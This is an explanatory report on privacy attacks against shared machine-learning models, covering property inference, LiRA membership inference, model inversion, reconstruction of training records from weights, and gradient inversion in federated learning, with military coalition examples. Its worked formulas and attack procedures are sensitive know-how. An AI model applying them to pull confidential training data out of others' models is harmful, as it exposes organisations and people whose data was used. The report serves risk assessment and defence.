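### Accents and web traffic in 2013

Ateniese and colleagues introduced property inference before neural networks became the usual target. In one experiment, they tried to tell from speech recognition models whether all the speakers in the training set had an Indian English accent. The models represented each speech sound with 25 averages and 25 variances. The meta-classifier, a decision tree, classified each sound's entry separately and got 922 out of 1,016 right. It detected 91% of the Indian English entries, but a quarter of the entries it labeled Indian English were not. When the researchers kept only the five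 sounds that differed most between accents, it got 306 out of 314 right.

The researchers used recordings made with similar equipment, so the decision tree was less likely to be recognising microphones instead of accents. They didn't test whether it could recognise microphones.

In the other experiment, they trained 70 support vector machines to distinguish web traffic from requests that look up internet addresses. For half of the models, all the web traffic went to Google's search engine, and for the other half none of it did. The meta-classifier found 93% of the models trained on Google traffic (recall), and 95% of the models it placed in that group belonged there (precision). But it used the training examples stored inside the models, so the result provides little evidence about models that contain only weights.

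In both experiments, either all or none of the data in each training set had the property. Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge that models trained this way would probably perform too poorly to sell. A real training set is more likely to be mixed, which should make the property harder to detect.

### Noisy images and patched computers

In 2018, Ganju, Wang and Yang extended property inference to fully connected neural networks, in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. They found that a model that recognised smiles also leaked information about how attractive the people in its training photographs were. They also inferred whether training images were noisy and whether the computers that produced the training logs had certain security patches, two properties that resemble facts about collection equipment.

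Stock and colleagues rebuilt the attack and tested whether it could detect noise in the training data. They trained some models on MNIST, a public set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, and others on copies with added noise. The meta-classifier told the two groups of models apart every time. It was also 99.3% accurate at telling whether an income-prediction model had been trained on equal numbers of men and women or on twice as many men as women.

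Noise in training images seems to affect model weights widely. Stock and colleagues used a method called t-SNE to plot models on a map that places those with similar weights close together. They did not give t-SNE any information about which models had learned from noisy images, but a simple rule based on a model's distance from the centre of the map identified the right group 86.7% of the time. The same method showed no clear separation for the income models.

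However, the noise was much stronger than most traces of a real sensor. It raised each pixel's brightness by 35 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of 10. The models trained on noisy images also averaged 88.3% accuracy at reading digits, compared with 94.5% for the others. The experiment suggests that weights could reveal a camera with a poor signal or an unusual brightness offset, but it doesn't show that they preserve the much fainter pattern that identifies an individual camera.

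A model can reveal facts about the equipment that produced its training data. Ganju and colleagues attacked a model that detects Bitcoin mining and was trained on data from performance counters, the parts of a processor that count events such as failed attempts to find data in fast memory. From the model, they could infer whether the computers that produced the data had patches for Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that can let a program read data it shouldn't have access to.

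The patches probably shifted the counts because they change how a computer works, even though they were unrelated to detecting Bitcoin mining. The computers being recorded also made the recordings. An attacker who learned that they lacked the patches would also know a way to attack them. In a military coalition, the equivalent might be an outdated software version in a radar or radio receiver, if that version altered every recording consistently.

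### Larger models

Attacks that read the weights need much more computing power as models grow. Stock and colleagues needed about eight seconds to train a shadow model for digits, but about five minutes to train a somewhat more complex one for faces. At those speeds, training 2,000 shadow models on one 14-core processor would take four and a half hours for digits and a week for faces. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* that the computing and memory requirements of reading weights are hard to meet for complex models.

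Liu and colleagues instead gave all the shadow models the same inputs and trained the meta-classifier on their outputs. This also avoids the problem of neuron order. The attack was 89% accurate against ResNet18, a widely used image recognition network, and 96% accurate when they also used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. A partner with white-box access can use this method too, since it can run the model as often as it likes.

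*Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) showed that a language model's outputs can also reveal the make-up of its fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on specialised data. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on 6,500 patient-doctor conversations, of which 30%, 50% or 70% involved female patients. The attacker had the model continue an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" thousands of times. Another language model then classified the sex of each invented patient, and the attacker used the share of female patients as an estimate for the training data.

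When Llama 3, an open language model, was trained on both sides of the conversations, the average error was 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. When it was trained only to write the doctors' replies, the error rose to between 6 and 24 points. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because patients' sex is usually apparent from what they write. A shadow-model attack based on how often certain words appeared did better in that case, with errors of 7 to 11 points.

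The model's tendencies from before fine-tuning can distort the estimates. In another set of conversations, 10.6% mentioned childbirth, but the attack on Llama 3 was off by 4.6 percentage points in estimating that share, even when the model was fine-tuned on both sides of the conversations. Before fine-tuning, the model generated conversations mentioning childbirth less than 0.3% of the time.

If this carries over to other subjects, an agency that fine-tuned a model on intelligence reports and then shared the model could reveal what proportion of the reports concerned a particular country. It could also reveal how many relied on intercepted communications, if the wording of the reports made that clear.

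### How much a positive result proves

Researchers usually test these attacks on equal numbers of models with and without the property. In practice, an attacker has to consider how likely the property was in the first place. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a positive result is right:

P = tq / (tq + f(1 − q))

In this formula, q is the probability the attacker assigned to the property before the attack. The true positive rate, t, is how often the attack detects the property when it is present, and the false positive rate, f, is how often it reports the property when it is absent.

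Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. If the attacker initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the partner used a secret sensor, a positive result raises this to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. The same result would raise an initial estimate of 50% to 90%.

The attack is therefore most useful for confirming a suspicion. A partner who had seen an unfamiliar pod on an ally's aircraft would learn more from a positive result than one who tested for dozens of sensors without a reason to suspect any of them. A second positive result would raise a 50% probability to 90%, but only if its errors were independent of those in the first, and two meta-classifiers applied to the same weights might make the same mistake.

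### Attempts to hide a property

Stock and colleagues tried to remove a property from trained models by adjusting each model's weights until a given meta-classifier could no longer identify which property the training data had. This reduced the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, but it didn't reliably protect them from other meta-classifiers. Even after they adjusted digit models against 15 meta-classifiers in turn, some new ones still identified the property in most or all of the models. Different meta-classifiers relied on different weights, so the researchers concluded that it may be impossible to remove a property completely after training without making the model much less useful.

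*Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against attackers who adapt. In its example, a bank shares a model that predicts which customers will open a long-term deposit, and a rival wants to know whether more than 5% of the customers in the training data had defaulted on their debts. The rival trains its meta-classifier to give more weight to shadow models that resemble the bank's.

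The bank prepares for this by simulating the rival. It changes its model to increase

(the rival's error) − λ (the model's own error)

where λ sets how much weight the bank gives to keeping its model accurate. The simulated rival then retrains its meta-classifier against the changed model, and the process repeats. In tests, the defence cut the rival's success to 55% with white-box access and 52% with black-box access, when guessing would achieve 50%.

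The defended model was still about 90% accurate at predicting deposits, but about 88% of the customers in the dataset didn't open one, so always predicting "no" would do almost as well. The network was also very small, with 32 and 16 neurons in its two hidden layers. Large image models could be much harder to protect.

Another defence changes what a language model tends to write. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) used two alignment methods, DPO and GRPO, to reward the model for inventing equal numbers of male and female patients, whatever the proportion in the training data. Developers normally use these methods to make models more helpful or safer. The table shows the results for models that learned from both sides of the conversations. Larger attack errors mean better protection, and F1 measures the quality of the medical answers.

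| Defence | Error when the attacker counts patients (percentage points) | Error when the attacker uses word frequencies (percentage points) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 |
| Balancing the training data | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 |
| Attacker always guesses 50% | 13.0 | 13.0 | – |

With either alignment method, an attacker who counted patients did no better than guessing. An attacker who trained shadow models to use word frequencies could still do better, because the defence left some links between certain words and the proportion of women. Balancing the training data protected against both attacks, but the owner has to do it before training and may have to discard data.

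Huang and colleagues tested only attacks on the model's outputs. Someone with the weights might find traces of the original data that no longer affect what the model writes. In federated learning, the other partners would also have copies of the joint model from before the alignment.

All these defences require the owner to know which property to hide. A partner that hides its camera's resolution may still reveal how many of its images it took at night. Resolution may also be harder to hide than a bank's default rate, because the usefulness of a model trained on sharp images may depend on its ability to recognise fine detail.

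### Do facts about a whole dataset matter?

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that property inference poses little risk to privacy because it reveals facts about a whole dataset rather than any particular person. In one of his examples, an attacker learns that a model's training images were noisy, which might embarrass the model's producer but would reveal almost nothing about the individuals in the data. He worries that European rules treat sharing a model as if it were as risky as sharing personal data, and that the resulting precautions make models less accurate.

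This is a reasonable argument about personal privacy, but organisations also have secrets of their own. Huang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company that doesn't want competitors to know that most of its customers have low incomes. News of a high default rate at the bank in Yang and colleagues' example could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. In a military coalition, the secret might be a camera's resolution or the fact that the training set has no recordings of a new submarine. An enemy could exploit either fact, even though neither concerns an identifiable person.

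Domingo-Ferrer makes an exception for federated learning when a participant's data comes from one person or a few people. If a phone trains a model on its owner's health measurements, a fact about the data is also a fact about the owner. The same reasoning applies to a coalition partner whose data all comes from one radar, since a fact about the recordings may also be a fact about the radar.

### Inferring a military sensor

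None of these studies inferred a military sensor from a model's weights, but some people in the defence industry treat the risk as established. In *Securing Sensitive AI* (2025), Austin Amaya and Matthew McDonald of the US government contractor ECS write that attackers with a model's weights can discover "hidden sensor characteristics", but they cite no experiment.

One obstacle is finding suitable data for the shadow models. *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks* (Berthold, 2025) criticises earlier work for assuming that the attacker has data very similar to the target's. A coalition partner has similar data from its own missions, but no recordings from a sensor that its ally keeps secret. It would have to simulate them, for example by blurring its own images or adding noise, and it could test only for characteristics it had thought of. A meta-classifier trained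 to choose between 10-centimetre and 30-centimetre pixels would output one of those sizes even if the true size was 5 centimetres.

Another difficulty is that owners use their sensors in different places and ways. If one ally's camera photographs deserts and another's photographs forests, a meta-classifier that appears to identify the camera might only be identifying the landscape. The medical studies of scanners had the same problem.

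A convincing experiment would record the same scenes with two types of sensor, train shadow models on each set of recordings, and then test the meta-classifier on models trained with data from other units of the same two types. Using other units would check that the meta-classifier recognised the type and not an individual device. The experiment should also vary each type's share of the data, because a secret sensor may have supplied only a small part of a coalition's training set. A sensor's owner is better placed to run this experiment than an attacker, since it already has the recordings, and could do so before sharing any weights.

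## What model weights reveal about individual training records

An attacker can also use a shared model to confirm that a record they already have was in its training data (membership inference) or to help recover a training record they have never seen (reconstruction).

### What membership would disclose

Learning that a person's record was in a training set usually reveals little else about them. Domingo-Ferrer points out that it reveals more when everyone in the data shares a sensitive trait, such as a disease. Military training data is like this because somebody collected every record in it. Learning that a satellite image of an airfield was in the training set reveals that the coalition had an image of that airfield from that day, and learning that a radio signal was in it reveals that the coalition had a receiver within range, tuned to the right frequency.

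An ally that suspects a record was used in training might get a copy of it from a leak, a briefing or a company that sells satellite images to both countries. An enemy has copies of its own transmissions, but a distant receiver would have recorded them with different noise and echoes. The experiments described below gave attackers exact copies, so they don't show whether the attacks would work with a different recording of the same event.

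### Testing the loss

Training reduces a model's error, or loss, on the training records. For a classifier, the loss on one record is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.60 gives 0.51. The simplest membership test treats any record with a loss below a chosen threshold as a member of the training set.

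*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tests whether low loss, meaning a small prediction error, identifies the images a model was trained on. The model sorted small photographs into ten classes. It was trained on 25,000 images from the public CIFAR-10 collection, with another 25,000 kept as non-members. The test was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the test treats as the most likely members, only 48% were members. Some images are so easy to classify that their loss is low whether or not the model was trained on them.

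Average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk to individuals. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about everyone, but only the first exposes anybody. They instead measure the share of training-set members an attack finds when it wrongly flags only 0.1% of non-members, and the loss test found none at that rate.

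Suppose an ally has 10,000 candidate images, of which 100 were in a partner's training set. An attack that correctly classifies 60% of members and 60% of non-members would flag 60 members and 3,960 other images, so only 1.5% of the flagged images would be members. An attack that finds 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about eight members and ten others, few enough for analysts to check by other means.

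### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues reached that 8.4% with a method called LiRA, which allows for how easy each record is. It has four steps:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on similar data, half of them with the record in question and half without it.
2. It runs the record through each shadow model and converts the probability of the correct answer to φ = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This spreads out probabilities close to 1, so that the values roughly follow a bell curve.
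3. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of φ for each group of shadow models.
4. It runs the record through the target model and compares how well the result fits each group:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

Here N is the height of the bell curve at φ. Suppose the shadow models trained with an image average 6, those trained without it average 3, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.996, φ is about 5.5 and Λ is about 20, which is good evidence of membership. For an easy image, both groups might average 6. The same φ would then give a Λ of 1, which is no evidence either way.

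LiRA used 256 shadow models on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and found 27.6% of members at the same 0.1% false positive rate. It found 1.4% of members for a small language model trained for 20 passes over its text.

The attack doesn't take much computation for models of this size. Each image model took about six minutes to train, so training 256 of them one after another would take about 26 hours. A version that needs less computation uses only shadow models trained without the record, so the attacker can prepare them in advance and reuse them for any number of candidates. This version found at most a fifth fewer members. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* describes another method that can work with a single reference model.

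An ally wouldn't need any of its partner's records to train the shadow models. Carlini and colleagues got equally good results when the shadow models and the target had no training images in common, as long as the images were of the same kind. When the images came from a different source, the attack found fewer members. Using the wrong model design mattered less, lowering the share of members found from 5% to 4% in one test.

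Unusual records are the most exposed. The researchers added 1,000 images from another collection to the CIFAR-10 training set and found them easier to detect than the ordinary images. Mislabeled images were even easier to detect. The only recording of a new submarine might stand out in the same way among hundreds of recordings of familiar submarines.

### How much careful training helps

Membership inference works best on overfitted models, which perform much better on their training records than on new ones. Jebreel et al. (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that earlier tests exaggerated the risk by attacking overfitted models. They repeated the attack on models trained with standard methods for reducing overfitting, such as randomly altering the training images. They also attacked models built by transfer learning, in which developers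 start with a model already trained on a large public dataset.

The table shows their results for CIFAR-10. The last two columns show how often a positive result was right when the attacker used a stricter threshold, intended to flag only 0.001% of non-members.

| Training method | Accuracy on new images | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate | Positives correct if 1% of candidates are members | Positives correct if 10% are members |
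|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA tests | 93.6% | 10.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 66.5% | 90.9% |
| Less overfitting and transfer learning | 97.0% | 0.5% | 49.1% | 70.8% |

The better-trained models were also more accurate, so this protection did not reduce performance. On a traffic-sign dataset, where the best model was 99% accurate, LiRA did little better than chance. It did better on CIFAR-100, where it found 2.4% of training-set members despite both precautions.

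If an ally thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular image was in the training set, a positive result from the attack at a strict threshold is right about 91% of the time, even against the best-protected CIFAR-10 model. But at that threshold the attack detects only about one in 1,200 training images, so the ally would almost certainly get a negative result, which would leave its estimate at about 50%.

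Owners can run LiRA to find exposed records before they share a model, but the results depend partly on chance. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the whole process 12 times with different random seeds. Of the 4,833 images flagged in at least one run, only 367 were flagged in all 12. Rankings of the images by score were more consistent across runs, so an owner would do better to review a broad group of high-ranking records than a short list from one run.

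Having the weights doesn't help an attacker much in testing whether a record was in the training data. According to Jebreel and Sánchez, attacks that use the weights are at best slightly better than attacks that use only the model's outputs, because the loss is the strongest single clue to membership. The weights matter more when the attacker doesn't have the record and wants to recover it.

### Model inversion

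Model inversion is the method behind the face recognition example from Sandia. To find an image *x* that the model strongly associates with a class *y*, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and minimises the loss:

min over *x* of L(f(*x*), *y*)

On its own, this tends to produce noise or a blurred average. Attackers get better images by training a generator, G, on similar pictures of their own. The generator turns a list of random numbers, *z*, into a realistic image, and the attacker searches for the *z* that minimises L(f(G(*z*)), *y*). The result will look realistic even if the target model contributes little, so it is hard to tell how much came from the target model's training set.

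*SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review and benchmark, compared ten reconstruction attacks, most of them forms of model inversion. Its main tests used models trained on 1,000 to 20,000 photographs of celebrities. None of the attacks recovered the training set exactly. The three that used generators produced the most convincing faces and did only moderately worse when the generator was trained on a different collection of faces, which suggests that the target model supplied some of the content.

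Models trained on fewer photographs leaked more. For each of 1,000 faces, the researchers used GPT-4o, an AI model that can compare images, to choose the closest of six reconstructions, each from a model trained on a different number of photographs. For one attack, GPT-4o chose the reconstruction from the model with the smallest training set for 349 faces and the one from the model with the largest for 54.

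Transfer learning made these reconstructions better. When GPT-4o compared reconstructions directly, it chose the one from the pre-trained model for at least 983 of the 1,000 faces at every training set size. Wen and colleagues think this is because a pre-trained model learns more features of the new photographs. A coalition that used transfer learning to protect against membership inference might therefore make model inversion easier.

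In another experiment, they put a black square in the corner of some training photographs, and two of the attacks clearly reproduced it. A camera that leaves a mark in the same place in every image, such as a dead patch or a line of on-screen text, might be exposed in the same way. However, the square measured 16 by 16 pixels, so it was far more conspicuous than sensor noise.

### Testing a military vehicle model

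*An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for testing military models against inversion before deployment. The US Military Academy at West Point sponsored the work. The tool reconstructs images for each class and averages the model's scores on four measures. It rates an average below 55% as low risk and one above 65% as high risk.

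The researchers tested the attack on a model that sorts photographs of military vehicles into five classes, such as tanks and air defence systems. They reconstructed 50 images per class, first with standard attack tools and then with tools tuned on the model's own training data. A real attacker wouldn't have that data, so the second test is closer to a worst case.

| Measure | Standard tools | Tuned tools |
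|---|---|---|
| A separate classifier recognises the class of the reconstructed images | 100% | 97% |
| Captions written by an AI model reveal the class | 15% | 28% |
| An AI model matches the images to the right class | 26% | 33% |
| A copy trained with the reconstructed images classifies the original training images correctly | 23% | 26% |
| Average | 41% | 46% |

Both averages fall in the low-risk band, and most of each comes from the first measure. Random guessing among five classes would be right 20% of the time, so several of the other scores are close to chance. The reconstructed images didn't help the attacker build a copy either. The separate classifier's accuracy on test images fell from about 70% to 25% after further training on reconstructions from the standard tools.

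Shumaker and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the target model's accuracy, which was only about 70%. A model of the same design that recognised everyday objects was about 95% accurate and scored up to 69%, which is high risk. A more accurate military model might therefore leak more. The tool measures only how well the reconstructions convey each class, not whether they match particular training images or reveal anything about the camera.

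### Solving for the training records

For some networks, an attacker can treat the weights as a set of equations and solve for the training records. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, use a theoretical result about networks that sort records into two classes. If training continues until the loss is almost zero, the weights approximately satisfy

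θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

Here θ is the list of weights, up to a scaling factor, xᵢ is a training record, and yᵢ is its class, written as +1 or −1. The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) describes how the model's output for that record changes with each weight. λᵢ is zero except for records on the margin, the ones closest to the boundary between the classes, so the attack can recover only those records.

A model that simply multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results shows how this works. Its gradient is the record itself, so the weights are a weighted sum of training records. If the records are (3, 1) in one class and (1, 3) in the other, both have λ = 0.25 and the weights are

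0.25 × (3, 1) − 0.25 × (1, 3) = (0.5, −0.5)

An attacker who sees only the weights (0.5, −0.5) can't recover the training records, because there are two equations and six unknowns: four numbers in the records and two values of λ. A large network has more weights and so provides many more equations. The network that Haim and colleagues trained on 500 small colour images had about four million weights. The images contained 3,072 values each, or about 1.5 million in all. With 5,000 images, there would have been more than 15 million unknown values, far more than the number of equations.

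The researchers started with 1,000 images of random noise and adjusted them, along with the values of λ, until the sum came close to the actual weights. They recovered dozens of the 500 training images, slightly noisy but clearly recognisable.

The conditions were unusually favourable to the attack. The network started with very small weights in its first layer, went through its training images a million times, and used only fully connected layers. Haim and colleagues found convolutional networks, a common type of image model, harder to attack. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on a convolutional face model trained on 1,000 photographs, the reconstructed images averaged only 0.04 on a similarity scale where identical images score 1.

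Later researchers extended the method to models with more than two classes and to transfer learning. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), however, these attacks still work only on training sets of up to a few thousand examples and mostly on simple networks. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reports better reconstructions from wider networks, in tests with 100 training examples. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) calls the theory behind the method incomplete. One gap is that more than one set of images might satisfy the equations, a problem that *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) examines for attackers who know nothing about the data in advance.

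Coalition partners often know more than the final weights. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) mentions a version of the attack that also uses the weights from before training, and partners in federated learning have both. *ImpMIA* uses the equation for membership inference, searching a pool of candidate records for those that best account for the weights. This could suit an ally that already has a collection of suspect images.

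### Memorised text

A language model can sometimes repeat passages from its training text. To test for this, researchers give the model the start of a passage and see how likely it is to produce the rest word for word. An attacker can do the same with a phrase that often opens a certain kind of report.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested both membership inference and extraction in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained more than 4,000 language models to run LiRA on targets with 10 million to 1 billion weights and up to 50 million training texts. They measured success by how often the attack gave a random member a higher score than a random non-member; guessing would do this 50% of the time.

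The attack scored between 55% and 70% on models trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs. It reached 80% on one model after ten passes through the training text. Larger models were also more vulnerable when trained on the same amount of text.

Texts that were easy to identify as members were not easy to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest for one model, 713 were members. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each and calculated the chance that it would produce the next 50. If that chance is *p*, the chance of success within *n* attempts is

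1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For the most exposed member of the training set, each attempt had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker would also need some way to recognise the right answer.

Hayes and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which researchers extracted pieces of copyrighted books from other models, whose weights are openly available. Popular books probably appear many times in those models' training data, whereas Hayes and colleagues' models were trained on each text once.

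An intelligence agency would probably fine-tune an existing model on its reports, going through them several times. Domingo-Ferrer cites a 2024 study which found that membership inference barely beat guessing on a language model's original training data but worked far better on fine-tuning data. The agency would seem to increase the risk by using a large model, by training it on only a few thousand reports, and by going through them repeatedly.

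Researchers inserted random sequences into training text and found that models memorised them early in training, even with common precautions against overfitting. Domingo-Ferrer argues that this finding overstates the risk for ordinary text, because random sequences are unusual and easy to detect. But intelligence reports contain map references, radio frequencies and serial numbers, which look much like random sequences, so the risk could be higher for them.

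### Do the sceptics' arguments apply to allies?

Domingo-Ferrer concludes that attacks on individual records are less dangerous in practice than the research suggests. A review he wrote with Jebreel and Sánchez found no membership attack that was both reliable and practical to run against accurate models that weren't overfitted. His case is strongest for large models trained on varied public data. Some of his arguments are weaker when the attacker is a military ally.

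One argument is that if a training set includes only some members of a population, a person can plausibly deny being in it, because a positive test result may come from someone else's similar record. This deniability protects a coalition less well. A test might confuse two nearly identical drone images taken a second apart, but either one would show that the drone had photographed the site.

A partner in joint training can measure how the joint model behaves on records the partner contributed and on similar ones it held back, then use the results to set a threshold for telling members from non-members. This weakens another argument, that attackers can't set an accurate threshold because they don't know how the target model behaves on its own training records. Jebreel and Sánchez's less reliable results depend partly on attackers lacking this knowledge. The partner's threshold might not suit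 images from an ally's different camera, and this approach doesn't work if the ally trained the model alone.

Attacks that involve training hundreds of copies of a model are more expensive against large models than small ones. Few attackers could afford this for a large language model, but a defence ministry could easily do it for a small vehicle classifier. The ministry may already have the training software and the exact model design from the joint project.

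Domingo-Ferrer's objections to reconstruction are more convincing. Trying every possible image is infeasible, since even a record with 64 bits of information would be as hard to guess as a 64-bit encryption key. Records with a few fixed fields are easier to guess. A log covering 200 sites, 24 hours and 50 frequencies has only 240,000 possible entries, and an ally could test them all. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack would produce about 240 false matches. If the log had 1,000 distinct entries and the attack found 8.4% of them, it would produce only 84 correct matches.

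He also points out that an attacker can't tell whether a reconstructed image is real without seeing the training data. An ally could sometimes check the terrain against a map or its own photographs, but a plausible picture of a tank would prove very little. Some researchers have reconstructed a missing record very well, but they assumed that the attacker has every other record in the training set. Allies rarely do, because each usually contributes thousands of records that the others haven't seen.

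Small military datasets meet some of the conditions for these attacks. They may contain only a few hundred examples of a rare vehicle or signal, and models trained on so little data tend to overfit. Owners can reduce overfitting and check which records are most exposed, but research on a "privacy onion effect", cited by Wen and colleagues, found that removing those records doesn't easily fix the weakness.

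## What partners can infer from updates exchanged during training

Partners who train a model together see both the finished weights and the updates that produce them, and an update can reveal more. The finished weights combine what the model learned from everyone's data over all of training. An update is the difference between two versions of the model, so it reflects only what the model learned between them, from one partner's data or, if the server has already averaged the updates, from a few partners' data.

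Suppose an ally has 6,000 images and trains in batches of 32. If it sends a gradient after every batch, the server receives 188 gradients per pass through the data, each calculated from at most 32 images. If it sends new weights once per round, each update depends on all 6,000 images, but the server gets another update from the same images every round. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) mentions attacks that accumulate information over several rounds.

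Protecting the updates doesn't protect the finished model, and vice versa. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), which CDEI, a British government data unit, published with NIST, treats the two as problems that need separate defences.

### Recovering a record by division

In the simplest case, an attacker can recover a training record from a gradient by division. Take a neuron in a fully connected layer that reads three pixels. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds a constant called the bias:

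z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Let g be the rate at which the model's error rises as z rises. Increasing b slightly increases z by the same amount, so the gradient of b is g. Increasing w₁ increases z by x₁ times as much, so the gradient of w₁ is g × x₁. Therefore

x₁ = (gradient of w₁) / (gradient of b)

and the same holds for the other pixels. If the pixels are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 and g is −0.4, the weight gradients are −0.08, −0.36 and −0.20, and the bias gradient is −0.4. Dividing each of the first three numbers by the last gives back 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5.

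When a batch has more than one image, the gradients are averages over the images. Suppose a second image has pixels 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, and its g is −0.1. The average weight gradients are −0.08, −0.185 and −0.115, and the average bias gradient is −0.25. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient now gives 0.32, 0.74 and 0.46, a blend of 80% of the first image and 20% of the second.

A partner can sometimes recover a single image from a gradient computed over a batch. Many neurons output zero for some inputs, and those inputs add nothing to the neuron's gradient. If only one image in the batch activates a neuron, dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns that image exactly (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*). In most image models, though, the fully connected layers come last, so the division returns the features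 that enter those layers rather than the pixels.

### A server that alters the model

A malicious server can recover some training images from the gradients it receives by adding a wide fully connected layer at the front of the model. In one version, each neuron responds only to images above a brightness cutoff, and the cutoff rises slightly from one neuron to the next. The gradients of two neighbouring neurons then differ only because of images whose brightness falls between their cutoffs. If there is just one such image, the server can recover it by dividing the difference between the neurons' weight gradients by the difference between their bias gradients.

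When Guo and colleagues tested this attack with 1,000 neurons, they recovered at least 60 of 64 images exactly, even when all 64 were in the same batch. They still consider the attack impractical because partners can easily notice the extra layer. Allies who had agreed on a model design would have a good chance of spotting the added layer.

Other attacks keep the model's design and change only its weights, so that one record dominates the gradient. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes that participants run statistical checks on the weights they receive before they train. It argues that these checks remove the serious threat from malicious servers, but the checks protect only the partners who run them.

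### Searching for a matching gradient

A curious server that leaves the model alone can still use gradient inversion, which means searching for inputs that would have produced the gradient it received. The attacker starts with random noise, runs it through the same version of the model and calculates the gradient. It then adjusts the pixels to bring this gradient closer to the real one, and repeats the process thousands of times. The aim is to find

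min over x, y of D(∇L(x, y), u) + λR(x)

Here u is the received gradient, x and y are the guessed image and label, and D measures how far u is from the gradient that x and y produce. R penalises unnatural images, such as those with abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The attacker can often find the label first, because in a typical classifier a single image makes the final layer's bias gradient negative for the correct class and positive for all the others.

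Researchers introduced the method in 2019 and soon produced nearly perfect copies of small images. According to *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), early versions performed worse on batches of more than eight images, but a later one handled batches of 48. Most of these demonstrations assumed a participant took a single training step before sending its update.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, tested how well attacks can reconstruct training images when a participant takes several training steps before sharing an update. They scored how different each reconstruction looked from the original, with 0 meaning identical and anything above 0.1 counted as a failure. For batches of eight small photographs, one attack scored 0.005 after one training step, 0.04 after two and 0.12 after four. Participants usually take many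 more steps, as in the Sherpa.ai experiment.

Larger images and batches also make the search harder. Du and colleagues prove that if a batch contains more numbers than the gradient, some other batch would produce exactly the same gradient. A gradient has one number per weight, so for ResNet-18, a common image model, it has about 11 million. A batch of 16 colour images of 512 by 512 pixels exceeds that, with 12.6 million values. In practice the attacks worked well only far below that limit, on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30.

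Even successful reconstructions lost details that an ally might want to hide. The attacks recovered the outlines of clocks but not the time shown, and backgrounds but not the text in front of them. A reconstructed image of a ship might similarly lack a legible hull number.

The early rounds were the riskiest. When Du and colleagues attacked one model throughout 100 rounds of training, reconstruction stopped working after about round 15. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because a well-trained model produces similar gradients for different images, which makes it hard to tell which image a gradient came from.

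It is less clear how much an attacker gains from knowing the victim's training settings, such as the batch size and number of passes. Coalition partners usually know these settings because they agree on them. In Guo and colleagues' test with five local passes and batches of 16, the same difference score was 0.11 when the server knew the settings, 0.17 when it guessed them and 0.33 when it treated the update as a single gradient. Du and colleagues found almost no difference between knowing the settings and ignoring them.

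### Object detectors and modern classifiers

Military image models often have to find objects as well as name them. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) ran what they believe are the first gradient inversion tests on object detectors. The test conditions favored the attacker, who knew the labels and received a gradient from one image after one training step. Several of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, a Swedish developer of federated learning software.

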